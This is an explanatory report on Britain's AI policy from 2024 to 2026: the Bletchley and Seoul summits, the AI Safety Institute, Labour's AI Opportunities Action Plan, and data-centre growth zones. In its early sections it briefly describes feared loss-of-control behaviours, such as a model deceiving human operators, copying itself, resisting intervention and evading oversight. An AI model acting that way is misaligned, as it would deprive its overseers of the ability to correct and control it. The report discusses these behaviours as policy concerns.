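# Britain's shift from AI safety leadership to a growth agenda under Labour, 2024 to 2026

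## What Britain had built by the July 2024 election

Under Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister until July 2024, Britain convened the first intergovernmental summit on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and founded a state institute to test the most advanced models. Labour won the July 2024 election, and its ministers came to treat AI mainly as a source of economic growth. They sought data centres and investment, and repeatedly delayed a promised law on the most powerful models. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026, and later that year he made AI safety the top priority in Britain's plans for its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Labour's ministers may have turned towards growth because they changed their minds about the technology, ran short of money or followed the United States. Weighing those explanations requires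 knowing what Labour inherited.

### Frontier AI and its dangers

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training, in which an algorithm finds patterns in a very large body of data and forms rules that no programmer wrote. Training and running the largest models takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute". "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments adopted a similar definition in November 2023, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some specialised systems whose abilities could cause harm. The definition contains no fixed technical test, and a frontier model of 2023 is soon overtaken by newer ones, so anyone writing a law for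 frontier AI has to set their own threshold.

The governments at Bletchley were worried about failures of control and about deliberate misuse, in which a model makes it easier for someone to do harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The Bletchley Declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, and disinformation as a risk that frontier systems might amplify.

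Loss of control can happen without a malicious user. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the same week, lists the abilities that might lead to it: deceiving human operators, making copies of itself without human help, and adapting when people try to intervene. A model might also help to build more powerful models, making progress too fast for the people meant to oversee it. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, wrote that some AI risks were already harming people and that the existence of others was "more contentious and polarising".

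### The Bletchley summit

The summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War. Sunak had agreed with President Joe Biden that June to host it, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Vice-President Kamala Harris attended, but Biden and President Emmanuel Macron of France did not, as LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit* (2023) noted. Elon Musk and executives from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also attended. The UK government's official list of participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also includes universities and research groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

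China's attendance was the summit's main diplomatic achievement. In his closing speech (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, UK government, 2023), Sunak argued that a serious safety strategy had to begin with all the leading AI powers, and noted that all of them had signed.

The signatories resolved to identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each would develop its own policies in response, including tools for safety testing and expertise inside government. They would also support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and meet again in 2024. The text is softer on companies. The signatories state that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and "encourage" them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

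The Declaration contains no binding duties, means of enforcement or funding pledges, and sets no level of risk at which development must stop. It says that national approaches may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and that governments should consider regulation that is "pro-innovation and proportionate". This loose wording probably helps explain why the United States and China both signed it.

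On the second day, a smaller group went further and agreed to a plan for testing frontier models both before and after release, with a role for governments, especially where national security was at stake, according to a UK government press release (2023). The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China, alongside companies that included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The part of Bletchley that dealt most directly with what companies do before releasing a model was therefore an agreement among Western governments, a few Asian partners and mostly American firms.

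The summit also led to an ongoing expert review of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, agreed to chair it. Sunak said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, had inspired the idea. The review's report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Britain commissioned the report and housed its secretariat.

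Some attendees thought the summit had the wrong focus. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that civil society groups there wanted governments to prioritise the harms AI already does to people's rights and daily lives, and that trade unions made a similar case in an open letter. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, an American research group, praised the testing commitments but warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". Her objection had some force, because a government whose testing regime relies on the goodwill of a few large developers comes to depend on them.

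### From taskforce to Institute

The British testing body began as a taskforce that Sunak's government announced in April 2023, seven months before the summit. Ministers told Parliament that its £100 million was to help the country adopt the next generation of safe AI. On 7 September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The same team researched safety, looked for uses of AI in public services and tried to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. In November ministers moved the safety research to the new AI Safety Institute, while the other two jobs stayed with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

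Sunak announced the Institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee. The Institute opened on the summit's second day. The government billed it as the first state-backed organisation of its kind, though the United States had announced a similar institute one day before the British launch, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Britain had the advantage of a working team, because the Taskforce's researchers became the Institute's first staff. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who had led the Taskforce, stayed on as chair. The Institute intended to hire more technical specialists, and companies and civil society groups had offered to lend it people. It also received priority access to public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI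 in Bristol.

The government promised to fund the Institute each year until the end of the decade at the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 level, provided the Institute could show that it still needed that much public money. Ministers had set up the Institute by policy paper rather than an act of Parliament, so later ministers could rename it, move it or change its work in the same way.

The founding paper gave the Institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out basic research on safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. It set four priorities for the evaluations:

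- abilities that could help criminals or attackers, for example in hacking or in chemical and biological science
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy
- the strength of the safeguards built into a model
- abilities that could lead to loss of control

The Institute's scope included both "safety" and "security" from the start. Discrimination and psychological harm were on the same list as weapons.

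The Institute's powers were much narrower. The UK government described it as "not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. Its evaluations could show what a model was able to do, but a company could read the results and release the model anyway.

The Institute relied on companies' promises for access to their models and had no legal means of speeding it up. Leading companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access, but the founding paper undertook only to "seek" the same for the Institute. CSIS counted seven laboratories in France, Britain and the United States that agreed, at the time of the summit, to let the Institute test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three companies had not yet given the Institute access before release, though five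 months was a short time in which to judge a new arrangement.

### The Seoul summit

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six weeks before the British election. Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol chaired the leaders' session by video, and ministers met in Seoul the following day. On 21 May the two governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had accepted. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names them. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

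AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, describes how the scheme was to work. Each company would assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would define thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and explain how it had chosen them. It would also set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguard could keep the risk below that level, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each company would publish all of this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

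These promises were more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, and they applied to the companies that build the models. But they were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". A company could change its approach if it publicly explained why, and it could withhold commercially sensitive details. The text created no outside body to check compliance. Bengio welcomed the commitments, but said in the UK government's press release that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

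In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union backed the creation of public safety institutes and declared a "shared ambition" to link them in an international network. The institutes might exchange information about models, build tests together and monitor incidents, but the statement obliged nobody to share anything. The Canadian government's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) records the network's launch in San Francisco that November, after Labour had taken office. Kenya had joined the group, but Germany and Italy, which had endorsed the Seoul statement, were not among the founding members.

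On the second day, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out shared risk thresholds in time for the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) gives two examples of a severe risk: a model that meaningfully helps someone make chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can evade human oversight. China attended these talks in person but is not listed as a signatory, although it had signed at Bletchley. The agenda now included innovation and inclusion as well as safety, so the summits had begun to broaden while Sunak was still prime minister.

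At the time of the election, no law required AI developers to give the Institute access to their models or to keep any commitments they had made in Seoul. The Conservatives had preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, while Labour had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models.

### How British government works

A promise of that kind has to pass through several institutions. The prime minister's office, usually called "No 10" after its address, 10 Downing Street, sets priorities and settles disputes between ministers, but runs few programmes of its own. The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and coordinates government departments.

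The Treasury is Britain's finance ministry, headed by the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who sets taxes and controls other departments' spending. The Treasury sets their budgets several years at a time in spending reviews. A department that wants money for something new between reviews must usually find savings or persuade the Treasury to pay, so the Treasury has a say in almost every policy, including AI.

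The King's Speech, which ministers write and the King reads at the opening of each session of Parliament, lists the bills the government plans to introduce. Both Houses must still pass each bill before it can become law. The speech is a good guide to a government's intentions because time in Parliament is scarce, and a proposal left out of the speech often waits for the next session.

DSIT was responsible for AI for most of this period. Sunak created the department in 2023 to give science and technology their own representation in the Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Its remit already included economic growth, according to *All change in government departments for the tech sector* by BCS, the professional body for computing, and in 2024 Labour added the government's main digital services. The same secretary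 of state was therefore responsible for both testing dangerous models and attracting the firms that make them.

Burnham abolished DSIT in his first week. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and the Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, online safety to the culture department, and science and innovation to an enlarged business department. Liz Kendall, the last technology secretary, left the government. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister, became minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, and could attend Cabinet but was not a full member.

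| Prime minister | Chancellor | Ministers responsible for technology |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak (Conservative), October 2022 to July 2024 | Jeremy Hunt | Michelle Donelan, technology secretary from February 2023 |
| Keir Starmer (Labour), July 2024 to July 2026 | Rachel Reeves | Peter Kyle, technology secretary, July 2024 to September 2025; Liz Kendall, technology secretary, September 2025 to July 2026 |
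| Andy Burnham (Labour), from 20 July 2026 | John Healey | Kanishka Narayan, minister for AI; Jonathan Reynolds, secretary of state for business, innovation, science and trade |

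## The AI Opportunities Action Plan: how it was made and what it asked for

On 26 July 2024, three weeks after the election, technology secretary Peter Kyle commissioned a plan for using AI to raise economic growth. In the same written statement, he repeated Labour's promise of a law to regulate the most powerful AI models. The plan came out less than six months later and ministers started work on most of it, but they kept putting off the law.

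### The commission

Kyle gave the job to Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research. In his statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), Kyle gave Clifford until September to deliver his recommendations. An AI Opportunities Unit inside DSIT would help carry them out. In the UK government's press release, *AI expert to lead Action Plan*, Chancellor Rachel Reeves called economic growth the government's "number one mission" and said AI could help by raising productivity.

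Kyle argued that the proposed law would support growth by "ending regulatory uncertainty" for developers. It would create no new rules for businesses that only used AI, and it would give the Institute a permanent statutory remit. He said he would consult on the law "shortly".

Clifford's remit covered only growth. The terms of reference, in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), required him to consider how Britain could build a competitive AI sector, spread the technology through the economy and use it in public services. They also covered what adoption depends on, such as data, infrastructure, government purchasing and regulatory reform. The document does not contain the word "safety". This is weak evidence that ministers had lost interest in safety, since Kyle had announced separate legislation on it the same day. But it meant the adviser with the most detailed brief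 on AI had no instruction to weigh growth against risk.

Clifford reported to Kyle, and DSIT officials supported him and were to help identify any conflicts of interest. Over the summer he took evidence from outside government, including from the Open Data Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for better use of data, as its *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver* records. He may have handed over a draft by September, but the plan's footnotes cite a web page consulted on 3 December, so work on the text continued well after the deadline. The government published the plan on 13 January 2025.

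### What the government accepted

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) contains 50 recommendations. Keir Starmer promised at its launch to "take forward all the recommendations" (*PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2025). The government's formal reply, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), was slightly more qualified. Ministers marked 47 recommendations "Agree" and two "Partially agree", and gave the remaining one neither label.

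The government partially agreed with two recommendations. Recommendation 13 proposed a collection of British cultural material, with copyright cleared, that developers abroad could license to train their models. Ministers offered only to consider what role the government might play. Recommendation 21 called for new visa pathways for graduates of leading AI universities. Ministers replied that existing visas already gave such graduates several routes into the country.

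Recommendation 24, the unlabelled one, was the most contentious. It called for reform of the rules on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections of works. Developers rely on this to train models, but authors, musicians and publishers often object. The government replied only that it had launched a consultation.

Law firms gave different totals for how many of the plan's 50 recommendations the government accepted. The official table supports 47, the figure in Wiggin's *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*. Burges Salmon's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and Government Response published* has 48, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025) reported that the government would implement all 50.

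Even an "Agree" often promised less than Clifford had requested:

| Clifford's recommendation | What the government agreed to do | Responsible body and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A long-term infrastructure plan with a 10-year investment commitment | Publish a compute strategy and set out a 10-year "roadmap" | DSIT, spring 2025 |
| 25. Commit to funding regulators' AI expertise | Ask regulators what they will need, then assess the answers | Sponsoring departments and DSIT, with Treasury support, spring 2025 |
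| 28. Require all regulators to report yearly on how they have enabled AI innovation | "Request" reports from regulators with significant AI activity | Sponsoring departments and DSIT, from spring 2025 |
| 36. Hire outside AI specialists, with pay of at least 75% of the private-sector rate | Build on existing recruitment work, with no mention of pay | DSIT, update in autumn 2025 |
| 39. A service to expand successful pilots, with central funding | "Scope the development" of such a service | DSIT, update in autumn 2025 |

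DSIT gave the same reply to six recommendations on data, numbers 7 to 12, saying it would "explore" how to take each one forward. It was cautious partly because the Treasury had not yet completed the 2025 spending review, so DSIT did not have the funds to commit. Clifford had described Britain as a medium-sized country with "a tight fiscal situation", and he designed much of the Plan to draw in private capital.

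### Laying the foundations

Thirty of the recommendations concern what Clifford called the foundations of AI: computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. The best known is recommendation 2, to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. The Resource is a group of public supercomputers that academics and small companies can use. Clifford wanted the expansion to start within six months. The government agreed, made DSIT responsible and promised, as a first step, a new supercomputer that would at least double the Resource's capacity.

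Clifford assumed in the Action Plan's footnotes that by 2030 each pound spent on AI chips would buy eight times as much computing power. On that assumption, the chips for twenty times the capacity would cost about two and a half times as much as those for the original capacity, excluding buildings and electricity.

Clifford also assumed that demand for compute would keep growing fourfold each year. Over five years that growth compounds to roughly a thousandfold, so the public machines would fall further behind the frontier even if ministers hit their target. He acknowledged this, writing that Britain had to "run to stand still", and expected publicly controlled compute to be the smallest part of the national supply. Most of the rest would come from private data centres, which the proposed AI growth zones were meant to attract, and from partnerships abroad.

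The UK government's infographic of January 2026, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), puts public computing capacity at 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 and 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. (An exaFLOP here is a billion billion calculations a second.) The target is twenty times the 2025 figure, so the government seems to be counting from 2025, after the Isambard-AI supercomputer had opened. This is much more demanding than twenty times the 2024 figure, which would be only 40 exaFLOPs. Isambard-AI, which was already part of the Conservatives' plans in 2023, is therefore included in the baseline, although ministers later cited its opening as progress towards the target.

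Recommendation 7 was for the government to choose at least five valuable public datasets and open them to researchers and companies through a new National Data Library. DSIT was to publish details by summer 2025. By January 2026 the Library had more than £100 million from the spending review and had begun asking researchers and businesses which data they wanted.

Recommendation 18 proposed a scholarship to rival the Rhodes and Fulbright schemes, with a first group of 100 students. DSIT and the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation, had until autumn 2026 to set it up. Ministers launched it early as the Spärck AI scholarship, which pays the fees and living costs of master's students at nine universities.

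### Adoption across the economy

The next 19 recommendations deal with getting people to use AI, first in government and then in business. Clifford complained that public bodies ran good AI projects separately and on a small scale. He proposed that departments look for promising uses ("scan"), test them quickly and cheaply ("pilot"), and spread the successful ones nationally ("scale").

For the first stage, recommendation 31 called for an AI lead for each of Labour's five missions, the party's long-term goals for government. DSIT agreed to appoint them and to report in autumn 2025. For the second stage, recommendation 38 called for faster purchasing, with light checks on small trials and heavier checks as spending grew. DSIT agreed to "scope and understand options" and to give an update in autumn 2025.

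The proposals for business depended more on persuasion. Under recommendation 48, the government would appoint "AI Sector Champions" in industries such as finance and life sciences to help companies draw up adoption plans. DSIT, the Treasury and the business department shared the job, with a deadline of summer 2025. Ministers had appointed eight champions by January 2026.

### "An AI maker, not an AI taker"

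The final part makes a single recommendation, the most ambitious in the document. Clifford expected a few frontier companies to gain great economic and political influence. He believed Britain could have a say in their decisions only if some were British or had strong reasons to work with the British state. He therefore wanted "national champions" at the frontier by the end of the decade, and thought the market would not produce them without help. His models were the Japanese trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, both of which steered investment towards favoured industries.

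Recommendation 50 was to create a unit called UK Sovereign AI. The unit could invest directly in companies, form joint ventures, find sites for computers, give firms access to public data and help founders move to Britain. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how companies governed frontier AI.

The government agreed to set up a "new function" and to give details by spring 2025. Its list of tools included growth zones, data, help with relocation and introductions to the national security agencies, but not direct investment. Ministers added that later, and by January 2026 the Sovereign AI Unit had up to £500 million to invest in and support British AI companies, with James Wise of the investment firm Balderton Capital as chair of its next phase. The budget is substantial for DSIT but small beside the tens of billions that a single large American technology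 company spends on data centres in a year. By then the unit's stated aim was leadership in "critical parts" of the AI industry, which is easier to achieve than creating a British rival to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Safety, regulation and the Institute

The documents published in January 2025 still supported work on AI safety, though critics of Labour's turn to growth often claim that safety disappeared from its AI policy that month. Clifford listed the Institute among Britain's main strengths, and in recommendation 23 he asked the government to "continue to support and grow" it, including its research on testing models and on society's resilience to AI. Recommendation 29 would expand its grants for outside safety researchers. Clifford also wrote that it was essential to "act quickly to provide clarity on how frontier models will be regulated". The law firm Osborne Clarke took this as a call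 to press ahead with rules for those models.

The government's reply to recommendation 23 went further than the recommendation. Ministers promised to consult on legislation to protect the public from the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models, and said they intended to make the Institute a statutory body. The reply gave spring 2025 as the deadline for these promises.

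In his speech, Starmer said the Conservatives had been right to set up the Institute, and that Britain would lead an international AI safety test later that month. But he disagreed with their approach beyond safety, saying, "We shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". He thought the state also had to make sure that Britain developed the technology and that working people benefited from it.

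Safety, which had been the reason for government action on AI at Bletchley, was now one of several conditions for growth. Kyle told MPs, "We have led the world on AI safety," and said the next responsibility was to lead in "seizing the opportunities" (UK Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, 2025).

Clifford valued the Institute partly for its usefulness to this project, describing it as a source of international influence and a draw for talented researchers. He wrote that any regulation of frontier models should make it a top priority to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that the Institute had built up. Preserving these mattered because AI companies gave the Institute access to their models voluntarily. The recommendation also gave ministers a respectable reason to avoid any law that those companies disliked.

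Starmer was more hesitant about legislation than his adviser Clifford, who wanted clarity quickly. The prime minister said, "We will test and understand AI before we regulate it". That principle has no obvious end point, since there is always a newer model to test. Starmer also told frontier developers, the companies that the promised law would bind, that he wanted Britain to be "the best state partner for you anywhere in the world".

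In one passage of the Plan, Clifford suggested that if regulators proved too cautious, the government could empower a central body to license trials of AI products that existing rules would forbid, and to take on liability for any harm. The proposal covered uses of AI in particular industries, not the testing of frontier models. The government later sought evidence on a similar scheme, the AI Growth Lab, in which companies would try out products under supervision.

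### Objections at the launch

Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner complained that the government had done nothing to clarify how it would regulate AI. The criticism was fair. Ministers had promised a consultation, and Starmer had pledged rules that were "proportionate and grounded in the science", but companies still could not tell which models the law would cover or what it would require. It was also a business complaint, since uncertainty about the law was itself a cost to investors, as Kyle had argued the previous July.

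Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement, doubted that the state was ready to buy AI at the speed Clifford wanted. In *Learning digital procurement's hard lessons*, he read the Plan alongside a report on technology suppliers that the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, published shortly afterwards. He argued that together they showed the difficulties and pitfalls of speeding up AI adoption in public services. The government answered that purchasing itself would change. It later introduced tenders designed to get regional products built within six months, and said in January 2026 that it had a commercial strategy for AI.

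His doubts have proved fairly well founded. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee had separately recommended a framework for buying AI, due in January 2026. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, the government postponed it to September.

The Plan also raised questions about electricity and privacy. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and Clifford acknowledged that building them carried sustainability risks. In January 2025 the government responded with an AI Energy Council, in which the technology and energy secretaries would meet companies from both industries to discuss supply, including small nuclear reactors. It also promised that the National Data Library would have "strong privacy-preserving safeguards" but gave no details, and it left the difficult decisions on both issues for later.

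### Delivery after a year

The UK government assessed its own progress in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, published on 29 January 2026, and counted 38 of the 50 actions (76%) as met. Liz Kendall, by then technology secretary, launched a public dashboard alongside the review. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far* reported that the prime minister's own data science team had built the dashboard.

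The score also depends on what counts as an action. Many of the January 2025 commitments were to publish a strategy, appoint someone or examine options, and a department can meet those without changing much outside Whitehall. In *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), the technology industry's trade body, techUK, noted particular progress on planning for compute, designating growth zones and setting up new institutions. It said the actions closest to everyday use were still under way, including taking pilots nationwide, helping small firms and settling regulatory uncertainty. It also cited government research from the same week that found British businesses were adopting AI cautiously and unevenly, mostly for narrow purposes.

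There were practical results too. AI was helping with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, about 2.4 million scans. Some other projects still had far to go. For example, only 1,000 officials in 22 local councils were using Minute, an AI note-taker.

The government made less progress on regulation than in other areas. Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) calculated that it had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. Regulators had received some money for AI expertise, including a £3.6 million fund, and were to start publishing annual reports. The government had also carried out the funding part of recommendation 23, giving the Institute £240 million in the 2025 spending review, and the Institute had tested 30 frontier models. But the government's own review does not mention two other parts of that recommendation, the consultation on frontier legislation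 and the plan to make the Institute a statutory body, which needed an act of Parliament. The spring 2025 deadline for both had long passed.

The National Audit Office does not appear to have audited the Plan as a whole. The closest independent check came from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, which examined the government's wider programme for digital public services. Its report *Rewiring the state*, published on 3 June 2026, concluded that ministers had "no clear plan" to achieve their vision and lacked overall measures of success. Poor data on digital spending made it hard to hold anyone responsible. The MPs dismissed a claimed saving of £45 billion a year as hype that damaged the government's credibility.

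The committee also found that public services depended on a few large suppliers, such as the American companies Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and called the government "worryingly comfortable" with this. The MPs were still urging ministers to develop "truly sovereign alternatives" almost seventeen months after Starmer asked whether Britain would be an AI maker or an AI taker.

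## Growth zones, computing power and investment deals

Labour relied on private companies to build most of the computing capacity that Clifford had asked for. The government's UK Compute Roadmap set out a need for at least 6 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity by 2030, according to Engadget's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*. Planners measure this capacity in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1,000 MW) of electricity, because power limits how many chips a site can run. Ministers committed £2 billion to expanding the state's own computing capacity, according to the government's one-year review. The expansion included a sixfold increase in supercomputer capacity at Cambridge, ministers told Parliament. For the rest, they offered companies easier access to power and land, and publicised the sums that companies said they would invest.

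### How a site becomes a growth zone

The government invited bids in early 2025. The UK government wanted former industrial land and places close to suitable sites for nuclear, solar or wind power. Local and regional authorities could apply, as could data-centre developers and energy firms. The guidance for applicants, the UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025), contains four minimum requirements:

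- at least 500 MW of power by 2030, roughly the demand of two million homes
- enough water for a site of that size, which the local water company must confirm in writing
- at least 100 acres of land ready for building by 2028
- planning permission, or a robust plan to get it by 2028

An applicant could prove its power supply with a letter from the grid operator or with detailed plans to generate electricity on site. It also needed letters of support from local authorities. Officials would favour bids that promised local jobs, training and low-carbon energy, in areas with spare grid capacity.

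Applicants could ask for government help, but officials warned that the "government's ability to accelerate power connection timelines is extremely limited". A site that relied mainly on ministers for an early connection was unlikely to succeed. At this stage, designation mostly favoured places that had already secured power, which was the hardest requirement to meet.

### What designation changes

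In November 2025, DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) called slow grid connections the biggest obstacle to the zones and claimed that the government's measures could cut the wait for power by up to five years.

New projects join a queue to connect to the British grid, and many will never go ahead. By October 2026, 315 data centres were waiting for a combined 73 GW, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages*, while the country's peak demand is about 45 GW. DSIT planned to remove speculative projects from the queue and give growth zones and other strategic projects priority for the capacity this released. It would also let the grid operator reserve capacity for a zone at a particular connection point. A new Connections Accelerator Service would give zones engineering help, and ministers were exploring whether developers could build their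 own high-voltage lines and substations.

Most of the planning measures apply only in England. Ministers proposed that planning authorities give "significant weight" to growth zones, and proposed using existing powers to protect land for later expansion. They also wanted early notice of important applications so that they could "call in" some of them, which means making the decision in place of the local council. A £4.5 million team of specialists would advise councils. Ministers would also look at cutting the decision time from 18 months to 12 for the few very large projects that need national consent. Three of the five zones are in Scotland and Wales, where the devolved governments control planning, and DSIT promised only to work with those governments.

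### Who pays and who benefits

From April 2027, data centres in some zones are due to pay less for electricity. Wind farms in Scotland and northern England sometimes generate more power than the grid can carry south, and the grid operator then pays some of them to stop. A nearby data centre can use that power instead. DSIT proposed to pass on the saving as a discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East.

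DSIT estimated that this would save a 500 MW data centre up to £80 million a year. At the Scottish rate, that implies a site running at about three quarters of full capacity. The same site in the North East would save about £47 million a year. The zones in Oxfordshire and Wales are outside the listed areas.

Ministers said other customers would pay nothing extra, because the discount would match the saving to the system. Whether that is true depends on how the final scheme measures the saving. A data centre runs day and night, so it also draws power when the wind is low and there is no surplus. Ministers set a review for 2030.

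The direct payments to local areas are smaller. DSIT initially offered each zone up to £5 million for skills, start-ups and AI adoption. In England, councils can also keep all the growth in business rates, a tax on commercial property, for 25 years. DSIT estimated this would raise £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site.

Residents had little part in designing the scheme. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption examined ministers' meetings for its October 2026 report *Zoned Out*. *Zoned by the Applicants*, by the blogger europeanpowell, who advised on the report, summarises its findings. Businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministerial meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Ministers had one meeting with a trade union. They also met two community groups, but only after deciding to designate those groups' areas. Five of the ten local authorities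 and devolved governments affected had no contact with DSIT's ministers or most senior officials before designation, apart from the formal applications.

A programme to attract data-centre developers will involve many meetings with them, and the records omit conversations with more junior officials. But the records support the complaint that ministers heard little from anyone with a reason to object. By November 2026 the government's tone had changed somewhat. Engadget reported that Dan Tomlinson, the growth minister, had told the Financial Times that data centres would have to create jobs and invest in local communities to receive government support.

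### The five zones

By January 2026 the government had designated five growth zones and reported £28.2 billion of prospective investment and more than 15,000 expected jobs. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* cautions that these figures are mainly commitments and forecasts. The job figures come from ministers' announcements, such as *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* for South Wales and a written statement to Parliament for North Wales.

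| Zone and date of announcement | What ministers or developers promised | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire, January 2025 | 100 MW at first, rising to 500 MW | No private investment partner by April 2026 |
| North East England, September 2025 | 1.1 GW within six years; £10 billion, with a possible £20 billion more; 5,000 jobs | OpenAI's project paused since April 2026; other building work under way |
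| North Wales, November 2025 | 3,450 jobs | No private investment partner by April 2026 |
| South Wales, November 2025 | £10 billion; more than 5,000 jobs over a decade | First customer commitment for capacity announced |
| Lanarkshire, January 2026 | £8.2 billion; 3,400 jobs | £300 million of finance agreed in August 2026 |

The £10 billion for the North East, £10 billion for South Wales and £8.2 billion for Lanarkshire add up to the official total of £28.2 billion, so that total seems to include nothing for Culham or North Wales. This is consistent with Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs*, which reports that neither zone had found a private investor by April 2026.

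Jobs in the North Wales growth zone range from temporary construction work to research posts, according to Data Centre Review's *New North Wales AI Growth Zone promises to create 3,400 jobs*. Ministers paired the zone with a plan for small nuclear reactors at Wylfa on Anglesey. The reactors would not supply power until the mid-2030s, but a growth zone is supposed to have 500 MW by 2030.

Lanarkshire has made the clearest progress. DataVita, the developer, has secured £300 million from lenders including ING, Santander and the Scottish National Investment Bank, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*. It will use the money to expand its data centre and build a second. The National Wealth Fund, a state investor, guaranteed £202 million of the package, so the public carries much of the risk if DataVita cannot repay. The £300 million is firmer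 than a pledge, but it is less than 4% of the £8.2 billion ministers announced for the zone.

### The North East in numbers

The North East zone has two main sites, at Blyth in Northumberland and at Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside. In September 2025 the North East Combined Authority promised in *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* that the zone would reach 1.1 GW within six years, more than twice the minimum for a growth zone.

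Cobalt Park had about 35 MW of data-centre capacity in April 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. That is about 3% of the promised total. None of that capacity resulted from the zone's designation, because Computer Weekly had reported that three data centres were already operating there at the time. Ministers said in March 2026 that building had begun in parts of the North East, but gave no figure for newly connected power.

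Ministers said the zone could attract £30 billion. BBC's *Two sites in North East become 'AI growth zone'* pointed out that £10 billion of this was for a data centre at Blyth that the developer had already announced. DSIT said growth-zone status could "potentially" bring another £20 billion from future partners. In reply to a later freedom of information request from Spotlight on Corruption, DSIT said the £20 billion was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, so no company had committed the money. In March 2025, six months before the zone was designated, the local council had already approved the ten large data centres planned for the area.

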